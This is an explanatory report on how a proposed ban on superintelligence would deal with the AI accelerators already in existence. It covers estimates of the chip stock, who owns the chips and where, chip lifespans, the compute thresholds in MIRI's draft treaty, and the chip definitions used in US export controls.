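# What a ban on superintelligence would do with the AI accelerators already made

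## What AI accelerators are and why a ban must deal with existing ones

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed mainly for the arithmetic of training and running artificial-intelligence models. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Companies, universities and governments own millions of them. In 2025 and 2026, campaigners and legislators in the United States and Britain proposed legal bans on artificial superintelligence, which is, roughly, AI that outperforms people at all cognitive tasks. A law can stop factories from making more accelerators, but the existing ones would still work, and people could use them to develop the superintelligence that the law forbids.

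### How accelerators work and how to count them

A laptop's main processor, its CPU, has a handful of powerful cores that quickly carry out varied instructions, such as opening a file, checking a password or redrawing a window. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, consists of billions of numbers called parameters, and nearly all of its work is multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the results. Most of those multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do many of them at the same time. An AI accelerator is built this way and gives up much of the CPU's versatility as a result.

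AI accelerators do AI work tens to thousands of times as fast as a consumer CPU, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website. The site accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want superintelligence stopped. The page gives a price of about $30,000 for Nvidia's H100, one of the most common accelerators in mid-2025, and compares its power consumption to that of an average American home.

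This report uses two similar-looking units, FLOP and FLOP/s. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total number of FLOP gives the size of a computation. FLOP/s, or operations per second, gives the speed of a chip. An H100 chip runs at about 990 trillion FLOP/s when it stores each number in 16 binary digits, and that speed defines the H100-equivalent, or H100e. A chip half as fast counts as half an H100e, so an authority can add different kinds of chips into one total. The H100e doesn't account for memory or the links between chips, though both matter in practice.

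Training sets or changes a model's parameters. The developer feeds the model data, measures its error, adjusts every parameter slightly, and repeats this a great many times. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question, without changing its parameters. The same accelerator can do both, so a chip that now runs a chatbot can later help train a new model.

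Frontier training, the training of the most capable models, needs thousands of accelerators at once because a single chip is too slow and has too little memory. One H100 working at half its top speed would take about 640 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, an amount of training computation that some thirty models had passed by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* of a draft treaty. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a research group in Berkeley, California.) A model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each would fill the memory of about 25 H100s before any working data is added. Developers therefore split the model and the data across many chips, which have to exchange results constantly over fast connections. *If Anyone Builds It* puts the requirement for a leading model in 2025 at more than 100,000 chips running for months.

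### What a ban would forbid

The proposals define superintelligence by what a system could do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the treaty that MIRI summarised, applies the term to any AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill in the US Congress, sets a lower bar. It covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as those able to plan and execute humanity's disempowerment.

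No inspector can apply either test in advance, because the system has to exist before anyone can find out what it can do. *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (Indiana Public Media, 2026) reports that Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, raised this objection to a city ordinance banning superintelligence. He compared the ordinance to a law against drugs that are "too strong". The objection is a good one against a ban that only defines superintelligence, but weaker against one that bases its duties on things an inspector can count beforehand, such as the size of a computation or the number of chips in a building. Scher and colleagues' text sets limits of this sort and presumes that anyone who exceeds them without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

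Bans also differ in whether they are permanent or are halts, which last only until certain conditions are met. The American bill combines the two. In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the sponsors promised to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator had established safety rules. MIRI's draft treaty would impose only a halt, even on superintelligence. The conditions for lifting it are undecided, but Scher and colleagues suggest a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend), agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored development project. They think this could take decades.

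For chips now in service, a twenty-year halt would differ little from a permanent ban, because accelerators last for years rather than decades and the halt would outlast nearly all of them. The difference matters more for what governments would do in the meantime. A government that expects the halt to end has a reason to preserve hardware and prefer measures it can undo, while one that regards the ban as final has much less reason to pay for storage.

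No national government appears to have adopted a ban on superintelligence by early December 2026. The American bill, introduced in both chambers in late September, went to committee (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress convenes in January (TechRadar, *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*). In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back it, but the government declined (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

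Bloomington, Indiana, got further than either when its council passed a ban on 4 November. Dave Rollo, the councilmember who wrote it, conceded that the city could not yet enforce it and said he wanted to push higher levels of government to act. Mayor Kerry Thomson then vetoed it. Askins (2026) reported in *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns* that she cited concerns about enforcement, legal authority, privacy and the local innovation economy, and that an override on 2 December would take six council votes.

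### The MIRI draft agreement

None of these domestic measures sets out in detail how an international ban would treat hardware. MIRI's Technical Governance Team attempted this in November 2025 with a model treaty of fifteen articles (the "MIRI draft agreement"). The United States and China would lead the treaty, and other states would join. An Executive Council, initially made up of those two countries, would decide unanimously, and a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, inspect facilities and monitor training. Training runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would need approval, would be monitored and could use only approved techniques. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Post-training, meaning further training of a finished model, would have a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP, and any training of a model that predates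 the treaty would count as post-training.

These limits are low by current standards. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the proposed ceiling. The treaty aims to preserve inference on existing AI, so people could keep using such models, but nobody could train a new one with that much compute. The table converts the limits into running times, assuming that each chip works at half its top speed and that linking many chips doesn't slow them down. The second assumption somewhat understates the times for large clusters.

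| Size of the computation | Rule above this size | 16 H100e | 1,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | approval and monitoring | 15 days | 5.6 hours | 3 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | no post-training | 5 months | 2.3 days | 34 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | no training at all | 4 years | 23 days | 5.6 hours |

The column for 16 H100e matters because the draft would require owners to move any larger cluster into a monitored facility. Someone with a cluster just under that size would have to run it undisturbed for about four years to exceed the top limit.

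Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that need further study, and they say they are not experts in international law. They also admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated this when the paper appeared in conference proceedings in July.

### Why control of new production is not enough

Monitoring the production of new accelerators would be far easier than dealing with existing ones. A few firms make nearly all advanced accelerators. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Inspectors at a handful of sites could therefore track every new chip from manufacture. They could not track the installed stock, meaning every usable accelerator already made, from so few sites, because its owners have spread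 it across many countries and smugglers have moved some of it.

Scher and colleagues reject the easier course of controlling only new production because the existing chips might already be enough to train a dangerous system. Nobody can prove this, because nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take. But even if it would take a thousand times more than any training run so far, better algorithms could bring it within reach of the existing chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that such improvements cut the computation needed for a given level of ability threefold each year, and at that rate a thousandfold margin would disappear in a little over six years. A ban that also restrained research into algorithms, as the MIRI draft agreement would, might make the margin last considerably longer, but it would still rely on a guess about how large the margin was to begin with.

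Scher and colleagues argue that existing chips' share of the world's supply is irrelevant, because a training run needs a certain number of chips, not a certain percentage of the supply. They are answering the usual objection that chip production has grown so fast that new accelerators will soon outnumber old ones, which would then not be worth years of searching. If the stock doubled every year, today's chips would make up an eighth of it after three years. Suppose, as a round figure, that ten million H100e exist when a ban begins and that inspectors find 99 per cent of them. The remaining 100,000 H100e, in a single cluster, would pass the 10^24 limit in under six hours.

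The phrase "in a single cluster" matters because a hundred thousand chips scattered through warehouses and back offices cannot train a frontier model until someone gathers them, connects them and supplies as much electricity as a small city uses. Each of those steps risks detection. A thousand chips are much easier to hide, however, and they need only 23 days.

The objection's second weakness is that it assumes production continues. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes to stop the manufacture of AI chips outright and says this would be simple. Under such a ban, no new chips would dilute the existing stock, which would shrink only as chips failed. The objection is still right about timing, because each month of unmonitored production adds chips that someone will later have to find. A government that cannot deal with factories and existing chips at the same time therefore has good reason to start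 with the factories.

Scher and colleagues grant that voluntary submission of chips is politically easier, but they doubt that it would give enough assurance. Some owners would refuse. More seriously, honest owners could not prove their honesty. China would assume that the United States was hiding chips, the United States would assume the same of China, and each might then hold some back as insurance. Suspicion would be enough to make the agreement fail, even if nobody cheated. This is a reason not to rely on voluntary declarations alone, though they would still shorten the search. The MIRI draft agreement combines mandatory reporting with supply-chain records, intelligence work and inspections at short notice.

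With current technology, inspectors need physical access to the chips, so they must know where the chips are. Engineers have proposed software that would let a chip report remotely on its own use, but it is at an early stage, and an owner could refuse to install it if nobody knew where the chips were.

An authority that has found the chips, or means to, can do several things with them:

- Registration: owners declare each accelerator's type, identity, owner and location to the authority.
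- Consolidation: the authority brings accelerators under inspection in a limited number of declared facilities, by converting existing sites or by moving the chips.
- Buyback: a public programme pays owners to hand their accelerators over.
- Disablement: technicians stop a chip from working, perhaps in a way that they can reverse.
- Destruction: they put it permanently beyond repair.
- Retained reserve: the parties to the ban deliberately keep some accelerators for use if someone breaks it.

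These options can be combined, and most of them depend on some form of registration. The MIRI draft agreement relies mainly on consolidation and requires oversight of any decommissioning or destruction, whereas the AI researcher David Krueger would dismantle the hardware. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that while the chips exist, a state that decides to break the ban could move quickly, leaving other states less time to stop it. They accept that risk to keep the economic value of running today's models, and they trust verification and enforcement to contain it.

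## How many accelerators exist, who holds them and how long they last

### The size of the stock

If a ban took effect at the end of 2026, the accelerators already made would have roughly the computing capacity of 50 million H100s. That total is extrapolated from figures by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, including about 4 million in the last quarter. According to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth held through 2026, buyers added about 29 million H100e that year, bringing the total to 49 million. A November entry estimated that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. Applying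 that rate to the 20 million gives 52 million.

Totals for AI accelerators go out of date quickly. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported more than 15 million H100 equivalents, which would draw over 10 GW, about twice New York City's average consumption.

The number of chips has grown more slowly than their combined speed, because each generation is faster than the last. Designers had sold about 21 million chips by late 2025. The newest Nvidia and Google models each equal roughly 2.5 H100e, so the roughly 30 million H100e sold in 2026 were probably about 12 million chips, bringing the total to around 35 million. If all of these chips ran at once, they would draw perhaps 25 to 30 GW, and their data centres would need about twice that, including cooling, networking and the rest of each server.

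The table adds up Epoch AI's chip-by-chip estimates, which end between September and December 2025, depending on the designer. The power column covers the chips alone and omits Amazon's oldest models.

| Designer | Chips (millions) | H100e (millions) | Share of H100e | Power (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 9.5 | 11.4 | 63% | 7.3 |
| Google | 5.7 | 3.1 | 17% | 1.9 |
| Amazon | 3.5 | 1.9 | 10% | 1.3 |
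| AMD | 0.8 | 1.0 | 6% | 0.6 |
| Huawei | 1.2 | 0.7 | 4% | 0.7 |
| Total | 20.7 | 18.1 | 100% | 11.8 |

The number of chips can be a poor guide to their computing capacity. Nvidia's H20, a slow model designed for the Chinese market, makes up 7 per cent of the chips in the table but only about 1 per cent of the capacity measured in H100e. A thousand of Nvidia's B300s equal about 2,500 H100e, and could reach the MIRI draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about nine days, compared with 23 days for a thousand H100s. More chips would mean more work for inspectors, but missing a fast chip would be more dangerous than missing a slow one.

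Epoch AI converts chips to H100e by their speed at 8-bit precision rather than 16-bit. Most chips run about twice as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit, so the choice rarely changes a total by much.

### How analysts estimate the stock

Chip companies don't consistently disclose how many accelerators they sell, so analysts estimate the number from revenue. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the company's reported income from computing products, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. It splits this among chip types using Nvidia's remarks to investors, then divides each type's revenue by a typical price. For the third quarter of 2025, for example, it attributes about $23.3 billion to the B300. At $43,000 each, that makes 541,000 chips, or 1.37 million H100e. The assumed price is a weak point in this method, because if buyers paid 10 per cent less, the same revenue bought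 11 per cent more chips.

Other designers disclose less than Nvidia, which has published shipments for its two latest generations of chips. Epoch AI therefore has most confidence in its Nvidia figures; it has least in its Amazon figures. Google has mostly kept its TPUs for its own data centres, so Epoch AI estimates their number from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. Its Huawei figures aren't based on a revenue model, and it warns readers in its notes not to take the error ranges for those figures literally. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of most of its 90 per cent confidence intervals is about twice the bottom.

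The estimates for Amazon give an idea of how large the errors can be. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* estimated that two data centres built for Anthropic held 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in January 2026. It guessed that this was about half of all the Trainium2 chips in service, and its sales data put the total at 2.5 million. Amazon disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million by early 2026, a figure that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) later used as a check. Some of the 1.1 million difference may have been chips awaiting installation. If the whole difference was an error, the estimated world total was too high by about 700,000 H100e, or 4 per cent.

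An error of that size is tolerable in economic analysis, but an inspector who compared Amazon's declaration with the estimate would have spent months looking for a million chips that didn't exist, or would have accused Amazon of hiding them. A government can use revenue-based estimates to judge roughly how large its task is, but they are too imprecise to show whether an owner has kept back 100,000 chips.

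Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI accelerators from the five designers in the table, so it leaves out gaming cards and other designers' chips. Its records start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others. It doesn't subtract chips that have broken or been scrapped. None of this changes the total much, because sales in the last two years were far larger than all earlier sales. Revenue figures also exclude chips that a designer has finished but not yet sold.

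Some of the chips sold are not yet running, because cloud companies need weeks or months to install new hardware. Chips equivalent to 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were operating if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two. A ban would have to deal with all 20 million. The 4 to 8 million in warehouses, lorries and unfinished halls would be among the easiest to divert, since no customer would notice a service going down.

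A supply-side forecast provides a check on these totals. In April 2025, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) used largely the capacity of the plants that package the chips and make their memory to predict a stock of 18 million H100e at the end of that year and 40 million a year later. The first figure was within about 10 per cent of Epoch AI's later estimate, and the second now looks somewhat low. The two methods share some historical data, so they aren't fully independent, but their agreement suggests that the total is unlikely to be several times too high or too low.

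### Owners, users and locations

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 per cent of the world's H100e at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone held about a quarter. The US government could therefore reach most of the world's capacity by dealing with five firms. The remaining 29 per cent came to nearly 6 million H100e, enough for almost sixty clusters of 100,000 each. If the proportions have stayed the same since then, other owners now hold about 15 million.

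The developers of the best-known models mostly rent their chips. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 and Anthropic probably used more than a million, nearly all of it owned by cloud companies. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100e, from its competitor xAI. Google owns more chips than its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, uses; the laboratory probably uses less than half of them. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the laboratories of Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's operating capacity.

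A ban that applied only to these developers would leave out more than half of the stock. Much of the rest is used to select advertisements and videos for social-media users or to run models from smaller companies, and its owners could use many of these chips for training instead. The duty to declare chips therefore has to fall on owners, whatever they currently use the chips for. The share left out could shrink in a few years, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding faster than the industry as a whole. In Epoch AI's illustration, two developers that together start with a fifth of world capacity and quadruple it each year while the total triples would use about 80 per cent within five years.

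The stock is even more concentrated by country. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. If the two countries led a treaty, about four-fifths of the stock would already be on their territory. These shares come from customs and production data, which are less reliable for chips that someone has tried to conceal. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had taken about 3 per cent of the world's stock to China by the end of 2025.

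The number of sites is harder to estimate. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of global AI compute, or about half a per cent each on average. Some of the other 56 per cent is presumably also in large data centres that Epoch AI has yet to add, rather than scattered among small owners. Epoch AI put the capacity of the largest site at 80,000 H100e in August 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025, and found that this record has doubled about every seven months. China's sites seem to be much smaller. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

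Only a small share of the chips sold can be located from public documents alone. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) compiled company announcements, filings and supercomputer rankings up to July 2026, and counted 460,904 deployed GPUs of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 4.3 million H100s and H200s, so the public record accounts for roughly one in nine. Governments publish exact figures for their national supercomputers, but private companies, which own far more chips, usually don't publish theirs.

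### What a year's delay adds

If a stock grows by a constant factor *g* each year, last year's stock was 1/*g* of today's, and the share made in the past twelve months is 1 − 1/*g*. Epoch AI measured growth of 3.3-fold a year from 2022 to 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, 70 per cent of all accelerators are less than a year old. The average includes an exceptional 2023, when, according to Epoch AI, quarterly additions were growing about sixfold a year. At the 2.5-fold rate since then, 60 per cent of the stock is less than a year old and 84 per cent is less than two years old.

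If negotiating a ban takes a year, chipmakers will therefore add more capacity during that year than in all previous years combined. At 2.5-fold annual growth, a ban starting at the end of 2027 would have to deal with about 125 million H100e, compared with 50 million if it started a year earlier. By late 2026 buyers were probably taking delivery of about 10 million H100e a quarter, so a month's delay adds more than 3 million, enough for over thirty clusters of 100,000.

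Delay adds less to the work of searching than these figures suggest. The estimates above imply that the number of chips rose by about 60 per cent in 2026, much more slowly than their total capacity, and most new chips go to a few large companies whose buildings are hard to conceal. But if inspectors miss a fixed share of capacity, the amount they miss grows in proportion to the total. Inspectors who found 99 per cent of the H100e at the end of 2025 would have missed 200,000, and inspectors who found the same share a year later would miss half a million.

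Growth may slow without any ban. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's sales figures include its next generation, Rubin. Spending on AI chips and data centres is also approaching $1 trillion a year, nearly 1 per cent of the world's economic output, and it can't keep growing by 70 per cent a year for long unless AI speeds up the whole economy. But a government that counted on a slowdown would be taking a large risk, because the stock would nearly double in 2027 even if sales stayed flat at 10 million H100e a quarter.

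### How long accelerators last

If every factory stopped making accelerators, how long the existing ones remained a problem would depend on their rate of permanent failure, meaning how quickly they break beyond repair. Operators have said much less about this rate than about other things that people easily confuse with it.

A server that a company depreciates over six years in its accounts may well still work in the seventh. Epoch AI found that older Nvidia generations tend to make up less than half of Nvidia's total computing power about four years after their introduction. This doesn't show that the older chips have worn out, because their share falls as Nvidia sells many faster chips. Owners also retire working chips because newer models can do the same job with less electricity and floor space. They would lose that reason if production stopped.

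Mentions in research papers roughly indicate how long people keep using old chips. Air Street Press projects that AI papers will mention Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, 15,327 times in 2026, almost exactly as often as in 2025. Mentions of the V100, released in 2017, fell by about a third. Papers appear some time after the experiments they describe, and mentions don't show how many chips survive. Still, these counts make it hard to believe that accelerators typically fail within three or four years.

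Interruptions are the best-documented kind of failure. In 2024 Meta trained the largest of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, and its engineers logged 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. They attributed 148 of these to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost 1.34 per cent of these chips in 54 days, a rate of 9 per cent a year.

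The true rate of permanent loss was probably lower than nine per cent. Meta's engineers were recording stoppages, and technicians can return some faulty chips to service by restarting, reseating or repairing them. The chips were also new and running at full capacity, and electronic equipment often fails more in its first months than in later years. But components age, and a 54-day log can't show how often chips fail in their eighth year. Epoch AI says only that AI hardware generally lasts for several years and that the exact figures are disputed. Nine per cent is therefore a reasonable rate to use in calculations, provided that one also tries much lower and much higher rates.

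Spare parts would slow the decline. An H100 usually shares a server with seven others, and a broken power supply or fan can idle all eight without damaging them. Once factories had closed, owners would take parts from dead servers to repair others. If 9 per cent of chips failed permanently each year and faults elsewhere in the server idled another 5 per cent, 22 per cent of the stock would still be working after ten years without spare parts, compared with 39 per cent if dead servers supplied enough of them. Salvaged parts would be less useful for repairing the accelerator itself, because the manufacturer bonds its memory and processor into one package using equipment that ordinary repair shops don't have.

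The next table shows what would be left of 50 million H100e at three constant rates of loss. The last column gives the time until only 100,000 remained, about the number needed for a leading model in 2025 according to *If Anyone Builds It*.

| Annual loss | Left after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Time until 100,000 H100e remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 54% | 204 years |
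| 9% | 62% | 39% | 15% | 66 years |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% | 28 years |

The longest times are almost certainly overestimates, because ageing would raise the rate of loss long before then. The ten-year column is more informative. At a loss of 9 per cent a year, 50 million H100e would shrink to about 19 million, roughly the world's stock at the end of 2025, so ten years of wear would undo about one year of production. Even at 20 per cent a year, more than 5 million H100e would survive the decade.

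### Waiting for the stock to wear out

A government might still find it attractive to wait for the existing chips to fail. It could close the factories and leave current owners alone, without compensating anyone or searching any buildings. Under a permanent ban, waiting would eventually remove most of the chips.

The plan fails if even a little production continues. A stock of 50 million H100e that shrinks by 9 per cent a year loses 4.5 million in the first year, and the industry would replace that in about six weeks at its late-2026 rate of production. An exemption for medical research, or a single country outside the agreement that has its own chip factory, could keep the stock from shrinking.

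Better algorithms could also offset the decline. Needing a tenth less computation each year for the same result would make up for a 9 per cent loss, and Scher and colleagues cite a threefold improvement. Wear would therefore reduce what the stock could do only if restrictions on research stopped nearly all algorithmic progress.

The chips that inspectors worry about least would also wear out fastest. Accelerators that serve customers day and night would fail at roughly the ordinary rate, while chips hidden and switched off in a dry warehouse would probably last much longer. Suppose that 1 per cent of the stock is hidden when the ban begins, and that running chips fail at 9 per cent a year and stored ones at 1 per cent. After ten years, the hidden chips would make up 2.3 per cent of the remaining stock, or about 450,000 H100e, enough to pass the 10^24 limit in little more than an hour if someone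 brought them together.

A government therefore could not rely on chips wearing out during the first ten years of a ban, when the stock would be largest and the inspectors least experienced. It would have to decide what to do with tens of millions of working chips. If the factories stayed shut, a permanent ban would need fewer inspectors in its third decade than in its first, and the government could budget for that.

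## Which processors a ban would cover

Before a government can register, move or destroy AI chips, it has to state in law which processors it means. The phrase "AI chip" isn't precise enough, because gaming cards, weather supercomputers and some desktop machines can do the same arithmetic as data-centre accelerators. Legislators can define the processors by the speed of a single chip, the purpose its maker designed or advertised it for, or the combined capacity of a group of chips. American export controls use speed and purpose, while the MIRI draft agreement uses combined capacity. Combined capacity suits a ban better, although it produces some odd results.

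### The speed of a single chip

The US Commerce Department has restricted exports of fast AI chips to China since 2022. The test it adopted in October 2023 starts from a score called Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. Running a neural network consists mostly of steps in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. MacTOPS is the number of these steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and the 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. An H100 performs 495 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. It performs twice as many steps on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP, so a maker can't change the score of such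 a chip by quoting its speed at another precision.

If the rule limited only TPP, a company could get around it by selling two small chips in place of one large one. The department therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. An H100 has about 814 square millimetres of silicon and a density of about 19.5. If Nvidia cut the design in half, each half would have half the TPP but the same density.

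An exporter needs a licence to send a data-centre chip to China if it has either

- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

A lower tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The 2023 rule let exporters of these chips notify the department in advance instead of applying for a full licence. Only the TPP limit of 4,800 applies to gaming cards, and cards above it qualified for the same advance notification.

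Nvidia soon designed products to fit these limits. Its RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a TPP of about 5,285. For Chinese customers, Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D, which has about 11 per cent fewer active cores and a TPP of about 4,708, 2 per cent under the limit. A buyer would need 113 of these cards to get the computing power of 100 RTX 4090s. The H20, Nvidia's slow data-centre chip for China, has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, both just below the lower tier. It has more memory than an H100, which makes it good at inference. In April 2025 the US government imposed a separate licence requirement on it.

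A limit on the speed of single chips has a worse flaw for a ban, because it exempts slower chips in any quantity. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, has a TPP of 2,000 and a density of about 2.5, so it falls below every threshold. Yet 100,000 V100s are as fast as about 12,600 H100s, and at half their top speed they would exceed the MIRI draft agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than two days. Customs officers can still apply a speed limit easily to a single box by looking up the model name.

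### The purpose of a chip

The Commerce Department treats gaming cards more leniently because its density test would otherwise catch many ordinary ones. The RTX 4080, for example, has a TPP of about 3,100 and a density above 8. This spares a large consumer market, and it weakens the controls only a little if most buyers use the cards for games.

Buyers can use chips for purposes the maker didn't intend, so a ban that covered only chips sold for AI would give people a new reason to train models on gaming cards. Scher and colleagues define AI chips as circuits designed primarily for AI computations, but they also include hardware designed for other uses that people can effectively repurpose. This addition closes the loophole, but the definition then excludes much less. They acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and they leave a more precise definition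 to an annex.

At the factory, a chip's design is a better guide to whether a ban would cover it. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors could currently recognise AI chips by their specialised matrix-multiplication circuits and their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast, expensive memory that sits right beside the processor. Gaming cards have these circuits but use cheaper memory.

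### The capacity of a cluster

Scher and colleagues count total capacity so that their rules don't depend on distinguishing AI chips from other chips. Their draft defines a covered cluster as any set of chips with more than 16 H100e, or a combined TPP above 253,440. Chips count towards the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their host machines exceed 25 Gbit/s, or if they are networked to perform workloads together. They chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres. Their examples of covered clusters include three servers with eight H100s each in one building, a pod of 32 of Google's TPU v6e chips, and every supercomputer.

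The networking test needs clearer wording. The draft applies the 25 Gbit/s limit to the total bandwidth between separate machines, so thirty homes with 1 Gbit/s connections could exceed it, although none has anything like a data-centre link. If the aim is to identify machines that can exchange data as quickly as those in a data centre, the limit should apply to each connection.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits of 16 H100e and 25 Gbit/s. According to a footnote, 16 is twice the amount that the book called clearly safe. Scher and colleagues also mention 8 H100e as a possible revision. At that level, an owner could keep one ordinary server of eight H100s but not two.

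Both numbers are far below the thresholds in earlier rules. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required companies to report clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100e. Scher and colleagues set their threshold some 6,300 times lower, at 16 H100e, and give several reasons for not going lower still. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so very few individuals own that many. Smaller clusters would also be increasingly hard to find, and a prohibited training run on 16 H100s would take an impractically long time.

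A cluster test treats fifty slow chips and sixteen fast ones alike, whoever made them. But an official who examines one chip can't tell whether the rule covers it, because that depends on what other chips are in the building or on the network. An owner could also escape the rule in an afternoon by moving half the chips to another site. The draft therefore forbids owners from splitting up a cluster to escape the definition or rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring.

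### How long a training run takes

The limit on clusters follows from the limit on training. If a chip performs *s* operations per second at top speed, then *n* chips perform *n* × *s*. Real training runs achieve only a fraction *u* of this, called utilisation, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. The time *t* for a training run of *C* FLOP is therefore

*t* = *C* / (*n* × *s* × *u*)

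An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision, so sixteen of them at 50 per cent utilisation perform about 1.58 × 10^16. They would take about 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which developers need approval, and two years to reach the prohibited 10^24. At 16-bit precision, both times double. The shorter times are the relevant ones for a legislator because Scher and colleagues count an 8-bit operation as a full FLOP and developers already train models at 8 bits.

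Scher and colleagues call 50 per cent utilisation realistic but optimistic. At 35 per cent, a two-year run would take almost three years. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that a two-year run would be unprecedentedly long and that someone might detect it, but that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s. Much of the protection therefore has to come from the long running time. This protection is weaker for post-training, because 16 H100s would pass the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days.

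The formula can be rearranged to give the largest cluster that a legislator can leave unmonitored: *n* = *C* / (*s* × *u* × *t*). If the prohibited run should take at least ten years instead of two, the limit falls from 16 H100s to about 3. If the ceiling on training were 10^25 FLOP and two years were enough, the limit would rise to 160. The limit therefore depends as much on the choice of ceiling as on any property of the chips. MIRI describes its choice of 10^24 as a gamble that this much computation is not enough to train superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist before the agreement.

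### Hard cases

The table applies the cluster limit and the American export test to seven Nvidia products, using the company's published speeds. The last column refers to each chip on its own.

| Processor | TPP | H100e each | Number that exceeds 16 H100e | Meets a 2023 US export threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | 1.00 | 17 | yes |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 5,285 | 0.33 | 48 | yes |
| A100 | 4,992 | 0.32 | 51 | yes |
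| RTX 4090 D (gaming) | 4,708 | 0.30 | 54 | no |
| H20 | 2,368 | 0.15 | 108 | no |
| V100 | 2,000 | 0.13 | 127 | no |
| DGX Spark (desktop) | 2,000 | 0.13 | 127 | no |

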